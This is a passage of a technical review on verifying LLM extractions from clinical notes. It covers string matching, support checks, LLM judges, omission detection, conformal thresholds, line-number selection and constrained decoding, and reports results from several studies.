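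Software can also match extracted text to the wrong passage, which is harder to notice than a failure to find a match. For example, a model might take a dose from an old medication list, and the software might link it to the same dose in today's plan, so the entry would seem current. Such repeats are common because clinicians copy text forward from earlier notes.

LangExtract tries to use order to match text that appears more than once in a note. The Elixir version looks for non-overlapping exact matches in the order the model listed them. If the model returns the same name twice, the library matches the second extraction with the second occurrence. This depends on the model listing items in order of appearance, which the documentation recommends but the library does not enforce. It also fails if the model skips the first occurrence, because a single extracted "CP" would then be linked to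 an earlier "denies CP".

Surrounding text is a better guide. edsnlp's *fuzzy alignment* describes a tool that transfers annotations between two versions of a document by comparing both the marked text and its context. Its developers see considerable room for improvement. An extraction system could do something similar by asking the model for a few words on either side of each item. For example, "CP overnight" occurs only once in the note. If the context is also identical, the software can record every possible position and let a person choose.

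### An audit of sepsis case reports

Noroozizadeh and Weiss (2025), in *Reconstructing Sepsis Trajectories from Clinical Case Reports using LLMs*, used string matching to look for invented content. They had language models turn 2,139 published case reports, which are journal articles about individual patients, into timelines. The patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each timeline lists events such as "fever", each with its time in hours before or after hospital admission.

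The audit covered ten reports and two open models from around the start of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B. Together, the models extracted 1,517 events. Software matched 1,352 of them to the reports, and reviewers checked the remaining 165 manually. The reviewers found no invented events.

All 165 flags were therefore false alarms. They made up 10.9% of all events. The rate was 14.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7.4% for Llama 3.3, and it ranged from 1 event in 125 to 38 in 101 across individual reports. In one case, a model wrote "PET/CT" where the report spelled out the name of the scan. In another, a model changed "deteriorated clinically" to "clinical deterioration".

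Some of the rewording followed from the instructions, which were to keep the original text where possible but also to split combined findings, so that "metastases in liver and pancreas" would become two events. The second, "metastasis in pancreas", is faithful to the report but does not appear in it as a continuous string.

The software accepted an event if all of its words occurred somewhere in the report, in any order, so a strict exact match would have flagged more than 165 events. For example, "metoprolol for CHF" would pass when checked against the invented note. No one reviewed the 1,352 events that passed, so the audit is good evidence against wholesale invention but weaker evidence against false combinations of real words. The software also removed added phrases such as "history of" before matching, so it could not detect when a model had presented a current illness as a past one.

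Such a test can miss a change in meaning. One of the audited reports describes a scan "suggesting abdominal granulomatous infection or neoplastic process", meaning that the patient might have an infection or a tumour. Llama 3.3 listed "abdominal granulomatous infection" and "neoplastic process" as two separate events. Both phrases are verbatim, but the timeline now contains two diagnoses where the doctors had suspected one or the other. The instruction to split combined findings may have contributed to this.

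A model can also describe an event correctly but give it the wrong time. The same patient died about six months after his diagnosis, but Llama 3.3 placed the death 1,440 hours, or two months, after admission. Noroozizadeh and Weiss consider wrong times for real events more common in this task than invented events.

String matching would be more useful with weaker models. Llama 3.1 8B, which the audit did not include, described this 57-year-old man as "18 years old", apparently because the example in the prompt was about an 18-year-old. Searching the report for that phrase would expose the error, but the looser test would miss it if "18" appeared elsewhere in the report.

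Clinical notes would probably produce more false alarms than these edited articles. The researchers also compared Llama 3.3's events with clinicians' annotations, using a model that scores how close two phrases are in meaning. Among the annotated events for which Llama 3.3 had produced a counterpart, 86% matched closely enough in the ten case reports but only 75% in 20 hospital discharge summaries. Noroozizadeh and Weiss attribute part of the difference to the many abbreviations in the summaries, such as "K" for potassium, which Llama 3.3 often wrote out. An exact search would reject "potassium" if the note contained only "K", so a hospital that reviewed every rejected item would spend much of its review time approving correct expansions.

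## Checking whether the note supports the meaning

A search for "Metoprolol 25 mg BID" in the invented note finds an exact match, even though the clinicians have withheld the drug. A support check can catch this error because it compares the meaning of each extracted statement with the words around the match.

### Checking one claim at a time

Suppose a model returns "Takes metoprolol 25 mg twice a day for heart failure" for this note:

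> 62 y/o M, SOB x3d, denies CP. Metoprolol 25 mg BID held for HR 48. ?CHF, echo pending.

The first step is to split the output into claims that could each be true or false on their own. The second is to find the passages relevant to each claim, including any that might contradict it. The judge, whether a person or a model, then compares the claim with those passages on five points:

- *Negation*: does the note affirm the finding or deny it?
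- *Certainty*: is the finding established or only suspected?
- *Timing*: is it current, past or planned?
- *Subject*: does it concern the patient or someone else, such as a relative?
- *Value*: do the numbers and units agree?

| Claim | Relevant passage | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| His usual dose is 25 mg twice a day | Metoprolol 25 mg BID | supported |
| He is taking metoprolol now | held for HR 48 | contradicted (timing) |
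| He has heart failure | ?CHF, echo pending | too definite (certainty) |
| The metoprolol is for heart failure | none | not stated |

The judgement can depend on which passages the judge receives. If it receives only "Metoprolol 25 mg BID", it cannot detect that the drug is on hold. The word "diabetes" will seem to describe the patient unless the judge also receives the heading "Family history" above it. The judges of the trial-abstract quotations had the same difficulty.

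*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a claim as faithful if a generic reader would agree that it is true according to the document. A claim is unfaithful if it contradicts or misinterprets the document, or if the reader cannot verify it there.

Splitting the output into single facts may do little to make checking more accurate. Si and colleagues had GPT-4.1 split claims from news summaries, answers to questions and other general text into single facts, then gave the facts to ten checkers. The checkers' average scores changed by at most half a point out of 100. Splitting is still useful to a reviewer, who can keep the correct dose in the example and delete the rest.

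### Clinicians, trained classifiers and LLM judges

Clinicians can interpret local abbreviations and recognise when a small change in wording matters. But they are expensive, so a hospital with hundreds of thousands of notes can have them check only a sample. They also disagree with each other, as the seven physicians who graded summaries with the PDSQI-9 did.

A trained classifier is a smaller model built for this one task. FaithLens, a classifier by Si and colleagues, has 8 billion parameters and also writes an explanation for each verdict. On 12 sets of general text, it had an average F1 of 86.4 out of 100, compared with 86.1 for GPT-5.2. Checking 1,200 claims cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. A hospital could also run a model of this size on its own computers, so notes never leave the building.

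However, none of the 12 sets consisted of clinical notes. The researchers also used cleaned versions of the tests, because an earlier team had found that about 9% of the original examples were ambiguous and 7% had the wrong label. A hospital can't remove ambiguous passages from its notes, and a classifier trained on ordinary prose may not treat the question mark in "?CHF" as a sign of doubt.

An LLM judge needs no special training, and a developer can explain local conventions in its prompt. It costs more per claim than a classifier, and its verdicts depend on the model and the prompt. For large collections of notes, it is sensible to run cheap checks on everything, use an LLM judge for the doubtful cases and have clinicians check some of its verdicts.

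### Substance-use diagnoses in 919,783 notes

*A Multi-Stage Validation Framework for Trustworthy Large-scale Clinical Information Extraction* (Mahbub, Dams and colleagues, 2026) applied this arrangement to US Department of Veterans Affairs notes for 178,467 patients with visits related to substance use in January 2023. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, searched each note for diagnoses of substance use disorder in 11 categories, such as alcohol and opioids, and returned 622,551 positive extractions.

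| Stage | Material checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase rules | 622,551 extractions | 81,368 removed |
| Similarity to the note | the remaining 541,183 | 9,457 removed |
| LLM judge | extractions without a matching diagnosis code, from 80,006 notes | F1 of 0.80 |
| Expert | a random 100 of those notes | 87.7% agreement with the judge on such extractions |

The first two stages removed 14.59% of the extractions, and the phrase rules accounted for nine tenths of that. These rules required an extraction to contain at least one phrase from a list that included "disorder" and "abuse", and none from a second list that included "history", "denies" and "rule out". Much of the rejected text was probably in the notes but did not state a current diagnosis, so 14.59% does not measure how often the model invented text. The rules applied only to the extracted text, so they would reject "denies alcohol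 abuse" but accept "alcohol abuse" if the model had dropped "denies".

For the second stage, a small model converted each extraction into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It did the same for every stretch of the note of the same length, moving along one character at a time. Software then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of embeddings, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

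The top of the fraction multiplies the corresponding numbers in the two lists and adds the results, and the bottom adjusts for the overall size of the numbers in each list. Identical texts score 1. Mahbub and colleagues rejected an extraction if its highest score against any part of the note was below 0.65.

This test allows for paraphrase, but it measures resemblance rather than support. "CHF" would score 1 against the invented note because the same three letters appear there after the question mark. The test is better at finding extractions that resemble nothing in the note. Some notes contained little more than "consult completed", yet the model returned diagnoses in every category for them. These notes were the main reason the test rejected 425 of the 1,332 extractions about inhalants.

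The judge, gpt-oss-20b, reviewed extractions only when the visit had no matching diagnosis code. It approved each one or supplied a correction. The extractions had an F1 of 0.80 when scored against its answers, with partial credit for overlapping words. Most errors came from treating template text or a patient's own account as a diagnosis, or from inferring a disorder from a description such as "heavy drinker".

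A clinical psychologist then reviewed 100 of the notes. On the extractions without a matching code, agreement between the psychologist and the judge was 0.80 by Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does. The extractions in these 100 notes had an F1 of 0.82 when scored by the judge and 0.78 when scored by the psychologist, so the judge slightly overestimated the extraction model's performance. Because only one expert reviewed the notes, the study can't show whether two psychologists would have agreed with each other more closely than the psychologist and the judge did.

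Extractions with a matching code never reached the judge. A matching code makes a diagnosis more plausible, but it covers the whole visit, so it does not show that a particular note supports the extracted text.

Mahbub and colleagues also tested whether the extracted diagnoses predicted which patients would attend specialist addiction care in the next three months. The extracted diagnoses predicted this better than the diagnosis codes did, with an AUC of 0.80 compared with 0.76 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction). The extractions therefore contain useful information, but this is weak evidence that they are faithful. A heavy drinker is probably more likely than average to need such care, so an extracted diagnosis of alcohol use disorder could improve the prediction even if the note does not support it.

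### Facts that are missing from the output

A support check examines only the claims in the output, so it cannot detect a fact that the model left out. Developers can ask an LLM judge whether anything is missing, but judges are poor at detecting omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied the notes that AI "scribes" draft from recorded consultations. The lead author works for a company that evaluates AI systems.

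The researchers first repaired a set of notes until each matched a list of facts from its transcript. They then made flawed copies, 293 with a fact removed and 202 with something added or altered. Eight versions of an LLM judge, all using the same GPT model, graded the notes against the transcripts. Some had instructions to check only whether the transcript supported the note, and others also had to check whether the note was complete.

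The researchers counted how often a judge scored the flawed copy below the clean one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. They also ran two versions with a Gemini model, and these scored above 0.95 on added or altered content and 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions.

In practice, a judge has no clean copy for comparison. The best version flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Fox and colleagues attribute this to the judge having no text in the note to look up when a statement is missing, whereas it can check an added statement against the transcript.

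To catch omissions, they had a model first list the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then check whether the note contained each one. Giving an ordinary judge such a list raised its score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.63 on a smaller set of notes. Requiring a separate verdict for every fact raised the score to 0.79.

The way the verdicts are combined also affects how many omissions are found. With about 38 facts per note, one omission barely changes the average. Clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts and flawed ones 92.9%. In the smaller set, a rule that flagged a note if any critical fact was missing found 20.6% of the omissions, while a threshold on the average found 7.6% with the same rate of false alarms.

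| Method, on the full set | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate check of each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists and checks the facts | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the best method missed most of the omissions. It found only 4 of 57 when the removed fact also appeared elsewhere in the note, and the fact-by-fact method found none of these. On 261 notes from commercial scribes, the two methods raised false alarms on 44.2% and 22.4% of the notes that an earlier review had cleared. A threshold set on the repaired notes was far too strict for real notes, which leave out more of the conversation.

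Doctors may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors and about the same share of the planted omissions.

Omissions should be easier to find when the output is a fixed form, because the form lists what to look for. For each empty field, the judge can search the note for a value. The judge still needs the ordinary support check, because going through the note's facts will not reveal one that the extraction invented. In Fox and colleagues' tests, the score based on fact-by-fact verdicts was 0.66 on added or altered content, worse than any of the eight ordinary judges.

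### Clinical information lost in de-identification

De-identification software can also remove clinical facts, as Llama-3-8B did with the Oxford records. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) measured this on 204 referral letters to rheumatologists and 2,000 American hospital discharge summaries. For each of several systems, they randomly sampled 500 wrongly redacted items. A computer scientist and a physician decided whether each redaction had changed clinically relevant information, and physicians rated the impact of those that had.

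| Text and system | Clinically relevant, out of 500 | High impact |
|---|---|---|
| Referral letters, Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 67 |
| Referral letters, Deidentify (adapted) | 22 | 15 |
| Referral letters, ClinicalBERT with Presidio | 14 | 10 |
| Discharge summaries, Deidentify | 444 | 387 |
| Discharge summaries, ClinicalBERT | 263 | 218 |
| Discharge summaries, Llama 3.3 70B | 252 | 195 |

The figures in the table are shares of each system's errors. Llama 3.3, the only generative model, has the worst share on the referral letters but made far fewer errors there. It wrongly redacted 2,404 items, compared with 18,485 for Deidentify and 29,609 for ClinicalBERT with Presidio. Multiplying these totals by the shares suggests that Llama removed about 430 clinically relevant items and each of the other systems more than 800.

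Physicians can't review every redaction, so Aghakasiri and colleagues tested two automatic measures. The first, from earlier researchers, has a model predict diagnosis codes from the note before and after redaction and calculates how far the two sets overlap:

overlap = codes predicted from both versions ÷ codes predicted from either version

This misses any change that leaves the predicted codes the same. Deleting "held" from the invented note would make metoprolol look like a drug the patient is still taking, but would probably not affect the predicted diagnoses. Test results, family circumstances and a patient's job can also matter for treatment without changing a code.

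The second measure, CIRE, divides the two versions into matching chunks of 20 tokens and uses Llama 3.3 to judge whether the redaction altered anything clinically meaningful in each chunk. The researchers compared both measures with human labels on 20 notes, using correlations where 1 means a measure rose and fell exactly with the labels and 0 means it was unrelated to them. The code-based measure had a correlation of −0.34 on the referral letters and 0.04 on the discharge summaries, compared with 0.78 and 0.40 for CIRE. Twenty notes are too few for precise figures, but the code-based measure was clearly a poor measure of what the redactions had removed.

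The same objection applies to checking an extraction by its codes. If "?CHF" and "CHF" lead to the same predicted code, the comparison will not reveal the lost question mark.

### Asking a model to check its own answer

The simplest automatic check is to send the output back to the model that produced it. *Self-Verification Improves Few-Shot Clinical Information Extraction* (Gero, Singh and colleagues, 2023) tested this with GPT-4 and two older OpenAI models. After the first extraction, the same model looked for missed items, found a supporting quotation for each item and removed any that the quotation did not support. In one example, the search for missed diagnoses added "liver fibrosis", but the last step removed it because the quotation showed that doctors had ruled it out.

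Self-verification raised F1 by an average of 0.056 across clinical notes and trial abstracts. Its steps had opposite effects. When GPT-3.5 extracted drug names from short passages of notes, the search for missed items raised recall (the share of true items found) from 0.928 to 0.946 but lowered precision (the share of returned items that were correct) from 0.929 to 0.881. With all the steps, precision was 0.942 and recall returned to 0.928.

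A newer model gained much less from a second pass in a different task. In the MEDIQA-SYNUR 2026 shared task, systems converted synthetic nursing transcripts into observations from a list of 193 types, such as mobility and oxygen saturation. Karim and Uzuner (2026), in *MasonNLP at MEDIQA-SYNUR 2026*, had GPT-5.2 extract the observations, using similar transcripts as examples. They then gave it the transcript and its first answer and told it to remove unsupported items, correct the format and add any missing observations that were clearly supported. F1 rose from 80.27 to 80.36 out of 100.

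The final output still had 608 false positives and 485 false negatives. The second pass could not have fixed all of them. More than a quarter arose because some identifiers in the reference answers had a leading zero, as in "03" for "3". In other cases, the model extracted something plausible that the annotators rarely recorded. For example, it returned a secondary diagnosis 61 times, while the reference answers contained only three. The scoring also required an exact match for free text, and none of the model's descriptions of pain matched.

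The small gain therefore suggests that a general instruction to review the answer adds little when the first prompt already contains the same rules and good examples. It does not show that GPT-5.2 cannot recognise unsupported statements.

### Setting a threshold for an acceptable error rate

A hospital may want to accept the extractions that are probably right and send the rest to a person. *Conformal prediction* is a family of statistical methods for choosing the cutoff. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (Shrestha and Kim, 2026) uses a version designed to keep the share of wrong answers among accepted extractions below a chosen rate.

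Each extraction first needs a confidence score. Shrestha and Kim took the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

If a dose has four tokens, three with a probability of 0.99 and one with 0.60, its score is about 0.87. People or a model then label a sample of extractions as right or wrong, and software finds the lowest threshold that meets the target. The following numbers are invented, with a target of 10%:

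| Accept scores of at least | Accepted | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |
| 0.90 | 900 | 108 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 800 | 72 | 9% |

The threshold would be 0.95, and a person would review the other 200 extractions. The scores do not have to be accurate probabilities, because if a model is overconfident, the labelled sample will contain more high-scoring errors and the threshold will rise.

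The guarantee assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the labelled cases and the future ones are alike enough that their order carries no information. A random sample of last month's notes meets this assumption if next month's notes are similar, but may not if the hospital adopts a new template, opens another clinic or changes the model. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies to the average error rate over many samples, so the error rate in a particular batch may exceed the target.

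Shrestha and Kim tested the method on 100 chest X-ray reports in which physicians had marked the findings. With a 10% target, it rejected 19.6% of the extractions by Llama 4 Maverick and 59.3% of those by GPT-4.1. The two models were about equally accurate, but GPT-4.1's scores separated right answers from wrong ones less well. With a 5% target, the method rejected every extraction.

On the half of the data kept for testing, 12.4% of GPT-4.1's accepted extractions and 13.0% of Llama's were wrong, slightly above the 10% target. One likely reason is that the method chose the lowest threshold that met the target in the labelled half, without a margin for chance. Stricter versions add such a margin and send more extractions to a person.

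A system can also meet an overall error target while making many errors in one category. Shrestha and Kim ran GPT-4.1 on 1,000 American drug labels. About 2.3% of the extractions were wrong, so a single threshold with a 5% target accepted every extraction. But about a quarter of the extractions from the sections on use in children were wrong, and a separate threshold for those sections rejected every extraction. In the X-ray reports, separate thresholds rejected all the findings that the radiologist had described as uncertain. A hospital that used only one threshold might therefore accept many errors of the "?CHF" kind and still meet its overall target.

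The method also depends on the accuracy of its labels. GPT-5-mini decided which of the drug-label extractions were correct, so the threshold limits how often GPT-5-mini would disagree with the accepted extractions. It limits errors to the same rate only if GPT-5-mini is right. Kim, Foty and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Verification of Large Language Model Extractions in EHR Data*, applied conformal prediction to 10,000 visits at 898 medical practices and also used an LLM judge. According to Shrestha and Kim, that study checked its thresholds against expert consensus.

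### When the judge makes the same mistakes

Suppose a model makes 500 errors in 10,000 extractions, and a judge model misses a fifth of them at random. Then 100 errors remain. But if 200 of the 500 come from reading "held" as "continued", and the judge makes the same mistake, it will approve all 200. It will also miss about 60 of the other 300, leaving 260 errors. The two models would agree on almost every entry about withheld drugs, which could make these entries look especially reliable.

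Mahbub and colleagues chose a judge from a different model family to reduce this risk. That should help with mistakes specific to one family, but some weaknesses are more widespread. The GPT and Gemini judges were both much worse at finding omissions than additions, and the three models that built the CIRCA dataset all added times that the notes did not state.

Aghakasiri and colleagues' results may show this problem. On the discharge summaries, CIRE's correlation with the human labels was only 0.33 for redactions by Llama 3.3, which was also the judge, compared with about 0.85 for those by the two other systems. The referral letters showed no such pattern, and with ten test notes of each kind, the difference could be due to chance.

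Adding more judges will not reveal an error that they all make, so clinicians need to check some of the entries that the judge approved. If they check 300 at random and find no errors, the true error rate among approved entries is probably below 1%. A sample of that size may contain few withheld drugs or suspected diagnoses, so clinicians need to sample these separately. A developer can also insert known errors, for example by deleting the question mark from "?CHF", and count how many the judge finds.

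## Systems that copy the source text without regenerating it

Developers can prevent misquotation, rather than check for it afterward, by having ordinary software copy the passage or by letting the model generate only tokens that continue a passage in the source. With either design, "Metoprolol 25 mg BID" in a note cannot be quoted as "Metoprolol 50 mg BID". The model still chooses the passage and can choose badly. Most tests of these designs used guidelines or general medical text rather than patients' notes.

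### Selecting lines by number

Pointer selection can work as follows:

1. Software divides the source into lines or sentences and puts a number before each one.
2. The model receives the numbered text and a question, and returns only the numbers of the relevant lines.
3. Software checks that those numbers exist.
4. It copies the lines from the stored original.

The invented note might look like this to the model:

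> 1: 62 y/o M, SOB x3d, denies CP.
>
> 2: Metoprolol 25 mg BID held for HR 48.
>
> 3: ?CHF, echo pending.

For a question about the man's drugs, the model should return "2", and the software then displays the whole second line. If the model returns "3", the reader sees an irrelevant line, and if it returns "7", the software rejects the answer. Neither mistake can change the dose. The length of the passage hardly matters, because the model generates a few digits whether the line has 5 words or 200. The numbers are printed beside the text, so the model doesn't have to count characters, which small models did poorly in the tests by Zhan, Wang and Huang.

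The developer has to decide how large each numbered unit should be. A whole line is too much for a field that should contain only a dose. Numbering every word would let the model select "25 mg", but it could also select "Metoprolol 25 mg BID" and omit the word "held". Larger units keep more of the context but return more unneeded text.

### Line numbers compared with direct copying

*SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) tested pointer selection on British clinical guidelines from University College London Hospital, the Somerset NHS trust and NICE, the national guideline body.

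| Guidelines | Questions | Average length | Source of the reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLH, acute care | 96 | 746 words | lines selected from the guideline |
| Somerset, mainly cancer care | 50 | 3,153 words | clinicians' own words |
| NICE | 500 | 5,224 words | GPT-4o mini, with expert review |

In every test, a model first chose the relevant guideline from a list. Under the COPY strategy, it then wrote out the relevant text verbatim. Under LINES, it returned line numbers, and software retrieved the text. The researchers compared the words in each answer with those in a reference answer. Precision is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer.

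| Guidelines and model | COPY: words | COPY: precision | COPY: recall | LINES: words | LINES: precision | LINES: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLH, gpt-oss-120b | 45 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 109 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| UCLH, Qwen 32B | 40 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 94 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Somerset, gpt-oss-120b | 41 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 147 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| NICE, DeepSeek-V3 | 66 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 223 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| NICE, GPT-5 mini | 69 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 441 | 0.15 | 0.94 |
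| NICE, Qwen3 235B | 46 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 225 | 0.29 | 0.85 |

LINES had higher recall than COPY in all six comparisons, but the difference was statistically significant in only three, both UCLH tests and the one with GPT-5 mini. Its answers were more than twice as long, and COPY had the higher F1 every time. Ive and colleagues conclude that line selection performs best, but this holds only if missing information matters much more than extra text. That may be reasonable for guidelines, because a doctor can skip unnecessary lines but cannot see what was left out.

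The comparison is also flawed because the two prompts had different instructions about length. With the COPY prompt, the model had to return the minimum set of lines that fully answered the question. With the LINES prompt, it had to return the maximum number of relevant lines, including any it was unsure about. Longer answers usually recover more of a reference, so the instructions could explain much of the difference in recall. A fair test would use the same length instruction for both strategies.

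An earlier study by the same group suggests that the instructions may not explain all of the over-selection. In *Clean & Clear*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B for the minimum relevant lines from six UCLH guidelines. The model returned every line in the reference answers, but on average only 43% of the lines it returned were in those answers. For the guideline on hot, swollen joints, the figure was 10%. This was a small model from 2024, and the automatic test ran each request five times. When seven doctors used the system with a single run per question, they reported one major omission in 39 ratings of answers to fixed questions.

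Neither study counted how often a model changed the wording when it copied text directly. The scores measure overlap with a reference answer, so they do not show how many misquotations LINES prevented. No experiment is needed to show that the text from LINES is verbatim, because this follows from how the software works.

Three clinicians on the *SafeLLM* team also rated gpt-oss-120b's answers to the 96 UCLH questions. They compared LINES with a strategy called Safety and did not rate COPY. Under Safety, the model was told to copy the smallest set of sentences that answered the question and to label each one as an answer, a required detail or safety-critical.

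| Clinicians' rating | LINES | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Very relevant | 69.8% | 85.4% |
| Irrelevant | 4.2% | 6.2% |
| Right amount of information | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Minor addition | 22.9% | 12.5% |
| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |

The most striking difference is in major omissions. When asked how to treat pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, the Safety strategy left out the follow-up with a cardiologist and the drug that protects the stomach during treatment. A doctor reading that answer would see only accurate sentences from the guideline. The instructions again differed, with one strategy told to be generous and the other brief. Finding no major omissions in 96 answers is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

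Line selection worked less well on long guidelines. In three of four tests on the Somerset and NICE guidelines, a strategy called JuniorDoc recovered more of the reference words than LINES. One model call drafts an answer from memory, as a junior doctor might, and a second searches for guideline sentences that support, correct or add to the draft. The second call writes out the sentences itself, so the result is not guaranteed to be verbatim unless the developer has it return line numbers instead. The method also suits guidelines better than notes, because a model may have learned how doctors usually treat pericarditis but not the details of a particular patient's case. With notes, a draft full of typical findings could steer the search towards those findings.

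### Looking up quotations in a database

In 2024, Matthew Yeung of Invetech, a company that designs medical devices, described a similar idea for healthcare called *deterministic quoting*. His system answers questions about a collection of documents with both commentary and quotations. Software first splits the documents into chunks, preferably paragraphs, and gives each a unique reference, such as the document's name and section heading. The model receives the relevant chunks with their references and writes an answer that cites them.

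The model also writes the text of each quotation, but the software discards it. The software keeps only the reference, looks it up in a database and inserts the stored paragraph. If the reference does not exist, the quotation is invalid. The interface displays the retrieved text on a blue background and the model's own words on white, so readers can tell which parts are exact.

In a preliminary test with GPT-4 on 60 examples, none of the text in the blue boxes was invented, as the design ensures. Invented content in the surrounding commentary fell from 12% with an ordinary system (about seven answers) to 2% (about one). The share of relevant quotations rose from 90% to 92%, a difference of about one answer. Invetech has not published the dataset, and the test is too small to show that the method improves the commentary, but it gives some reassurance that the lookup did not make the answers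 much worse.

References need more care in medical records than in a set of manuals. Yeung notes that several documents may contain a "Section 1: Introduction", and that a collection may hold several revisions of one document. A patient's record may contain dozens of notes with the heading "Assessment and plan". If the reference omits the date, the software could retrieve an exact paragraph from last year's note. If it also omits the patient's identity, the paragraph could belong to someone else. A developer can avoid both problems by building the reference from the patient, the note and the passage's position in the note.

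### Filling a template with sentences from the record

A copied paragraph displayed on its own is easy to check but may not read like an answer. Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025), in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, inserted exact sentences from the notes into short connecting text. They built the system for a shared task in which teams answered patients' questions using notes from American hospital stays. Answers had to cite the supporting sentences and be under 75 words.

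The system first selects the relevant sentences from the record. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from 2025, then writes a template for the answer, and software inserts the selected sentences into it. In the published example, the template begins "The emergency salvage repair was performed due to:" and three sentences from the record follow. One gives the reason for the operation, a ruptured aneurysm (a burst bulge) in the body's main artery. Another reports that the wound is healing well. All three sentences are copied exactly, but the template wrongly presents the healing wound as a reason for the operation.

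Because of the length limit, the model rewrote any completed answer longer than 75 words, so the final text was no longer verbatim. Kovács and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the template itself may contain errors. A product that shortens answers this way should not display the shortened text as a quotation.

Choosing the sentences was harder than copying them. The system cited 56.8% of the sentences that annotators had marked as essential, and 48.1% of its citations were to essential sentences. Replacing Gemma in this step with a much smaller trained classifier lowered the overall score only slightly, from 42.01 to 41.85 out of 100. A hospital could therefore use a small classifier to find the evidence and keep the generative model for the connecting text.

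*LIMICS at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Remaki, Violle and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which models selected sentences, reworded them as an answer and compressed the result. It scored slightly higher than the template system, with 54.2 against 52.1 for citing the right sentences and 35.5 against 31.9 for similarity to reference text. Copying brought no advantage under these scoring rules. But neither measure tests whether an answer preserved the wording or meaning of the sentences it cited, so the results can't show whether copying made the answers more faithful.

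### Blocking every token that would leave the source

Constrained decoding lets the model generate the quotation itself but prevents it from changing the words. Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026) present one version, Constrained Hybrid Decoding (CHyD), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They developed it for aircraft maintenance, where engineers must follow approved manuals exactly, and also tested it on medical text.

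CHyD has two modes. In standard mode, the model writes freely. When it generates an opening square bracket, the software switches to extraction mode, and a closing bracket switches it back. Suppose that the model has generated the tokens v₁, v₂, …, vₙ since the opening bracket. The set F of allowed next tokens is then:

F = {v : the sequence v₁, v₂, …, vₙ, v occurs as a continuous span of at least one source passage}

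Each token v has a score l(v), called a *logit*, from which the software calculates its probability. CHyD changes the scores first:

l′(v) = l(v) if v is in F or is the closing bracket

l′(v) = −∞ for every other token

The probability of a token is proportional to e raised to the power of its score, so a score of −∞ gives a probability of exactly zero. The other tokens' probabilities increase proportionally so that they add up to 1.

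Suppose the model has written "[Metoprolol" and, without constraints, would give "50" a probability of 0.60, "25" a probability of 0.30 and the closing bracket 0.02. Only "25" follows "Metoprolol" in the invented note, so the software blocks everything except "25" and the bracket. The probability of "25" rises to 0.30 ÷ 0.32, or about 94%, and that of the bracket to about 6%. The model would probably have written the wrong dose without this constraint, but now it can only copy the dose in the note or close the bracket.

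Searching the whole source at every step would be slow, so CHyD stores the text in a *suffix tree*. A suffix is everything from a given token to the end of the text. For "Metoprolol 25 mg BID", the suffixes are the full phrase, "25 mg BID", "mg BID" and "BID". Every continuous span of a text is the beginning of one of its suffixes, so the software can trace the copied tokens along the tree's branches to find which tokens may come next. If no token can follow because the copied text has reached the end of the source, the software closes the bracket.

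The constraint does not determine which of two real passages the model copies. If an old medication list in the same note contained "Metoprolol 50 mg", the constraint would allow both "25" and "50" after the drug's name, and the model's probabilities would determine which one it produced.

### How often the quotations matched

Signé and colleagues measured the result with *Extraction Faithfulness Accuracy* (EFA):

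EFA = quoted spans that occur in the source ÷ all quoted spans

This checks whether the quotation exactly matches text in the passages the model received, so it does not measure whether the quotation was relevant or whether the model quoted everything it should have.

The evaluation compared CHyD with two earlier methods, SEMQA and NEST. In SEMQA, the model writes quotations in brackets, but nothing prevents it from changing them. NEST copies stretches of the source mainly to generate text faster. The evaluation used three language models with between 4 and 12 billion parameters. One of the test sets, MESAQA, contains 2,999 medical questions, such as how exercise helps people with rheumatoid arthritis, with source passages averaging 831 tokens.

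| Model | EFA, SEMQA | EFA, NEST | EFA, CHyD | Seconds per answer, SEMQA | Seconds per answer, CHyD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.795 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.6 | 6.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.371 | 0.972 | 0.992 | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.624 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 2.1 | 6.4 |

With Mistral Nemo, nearly two thirds of the freely written quotations did not occur in the source. Larger and newer models do much better, even without any constraint. In the test by Windisch and colleagues, more than 96% of the quotations from trial abstracts matched the source. Constrained decoding would therefore remove few of the errors in a strong model's quotations, but it could greatly help a hospital that has to run a small model on its own computers.

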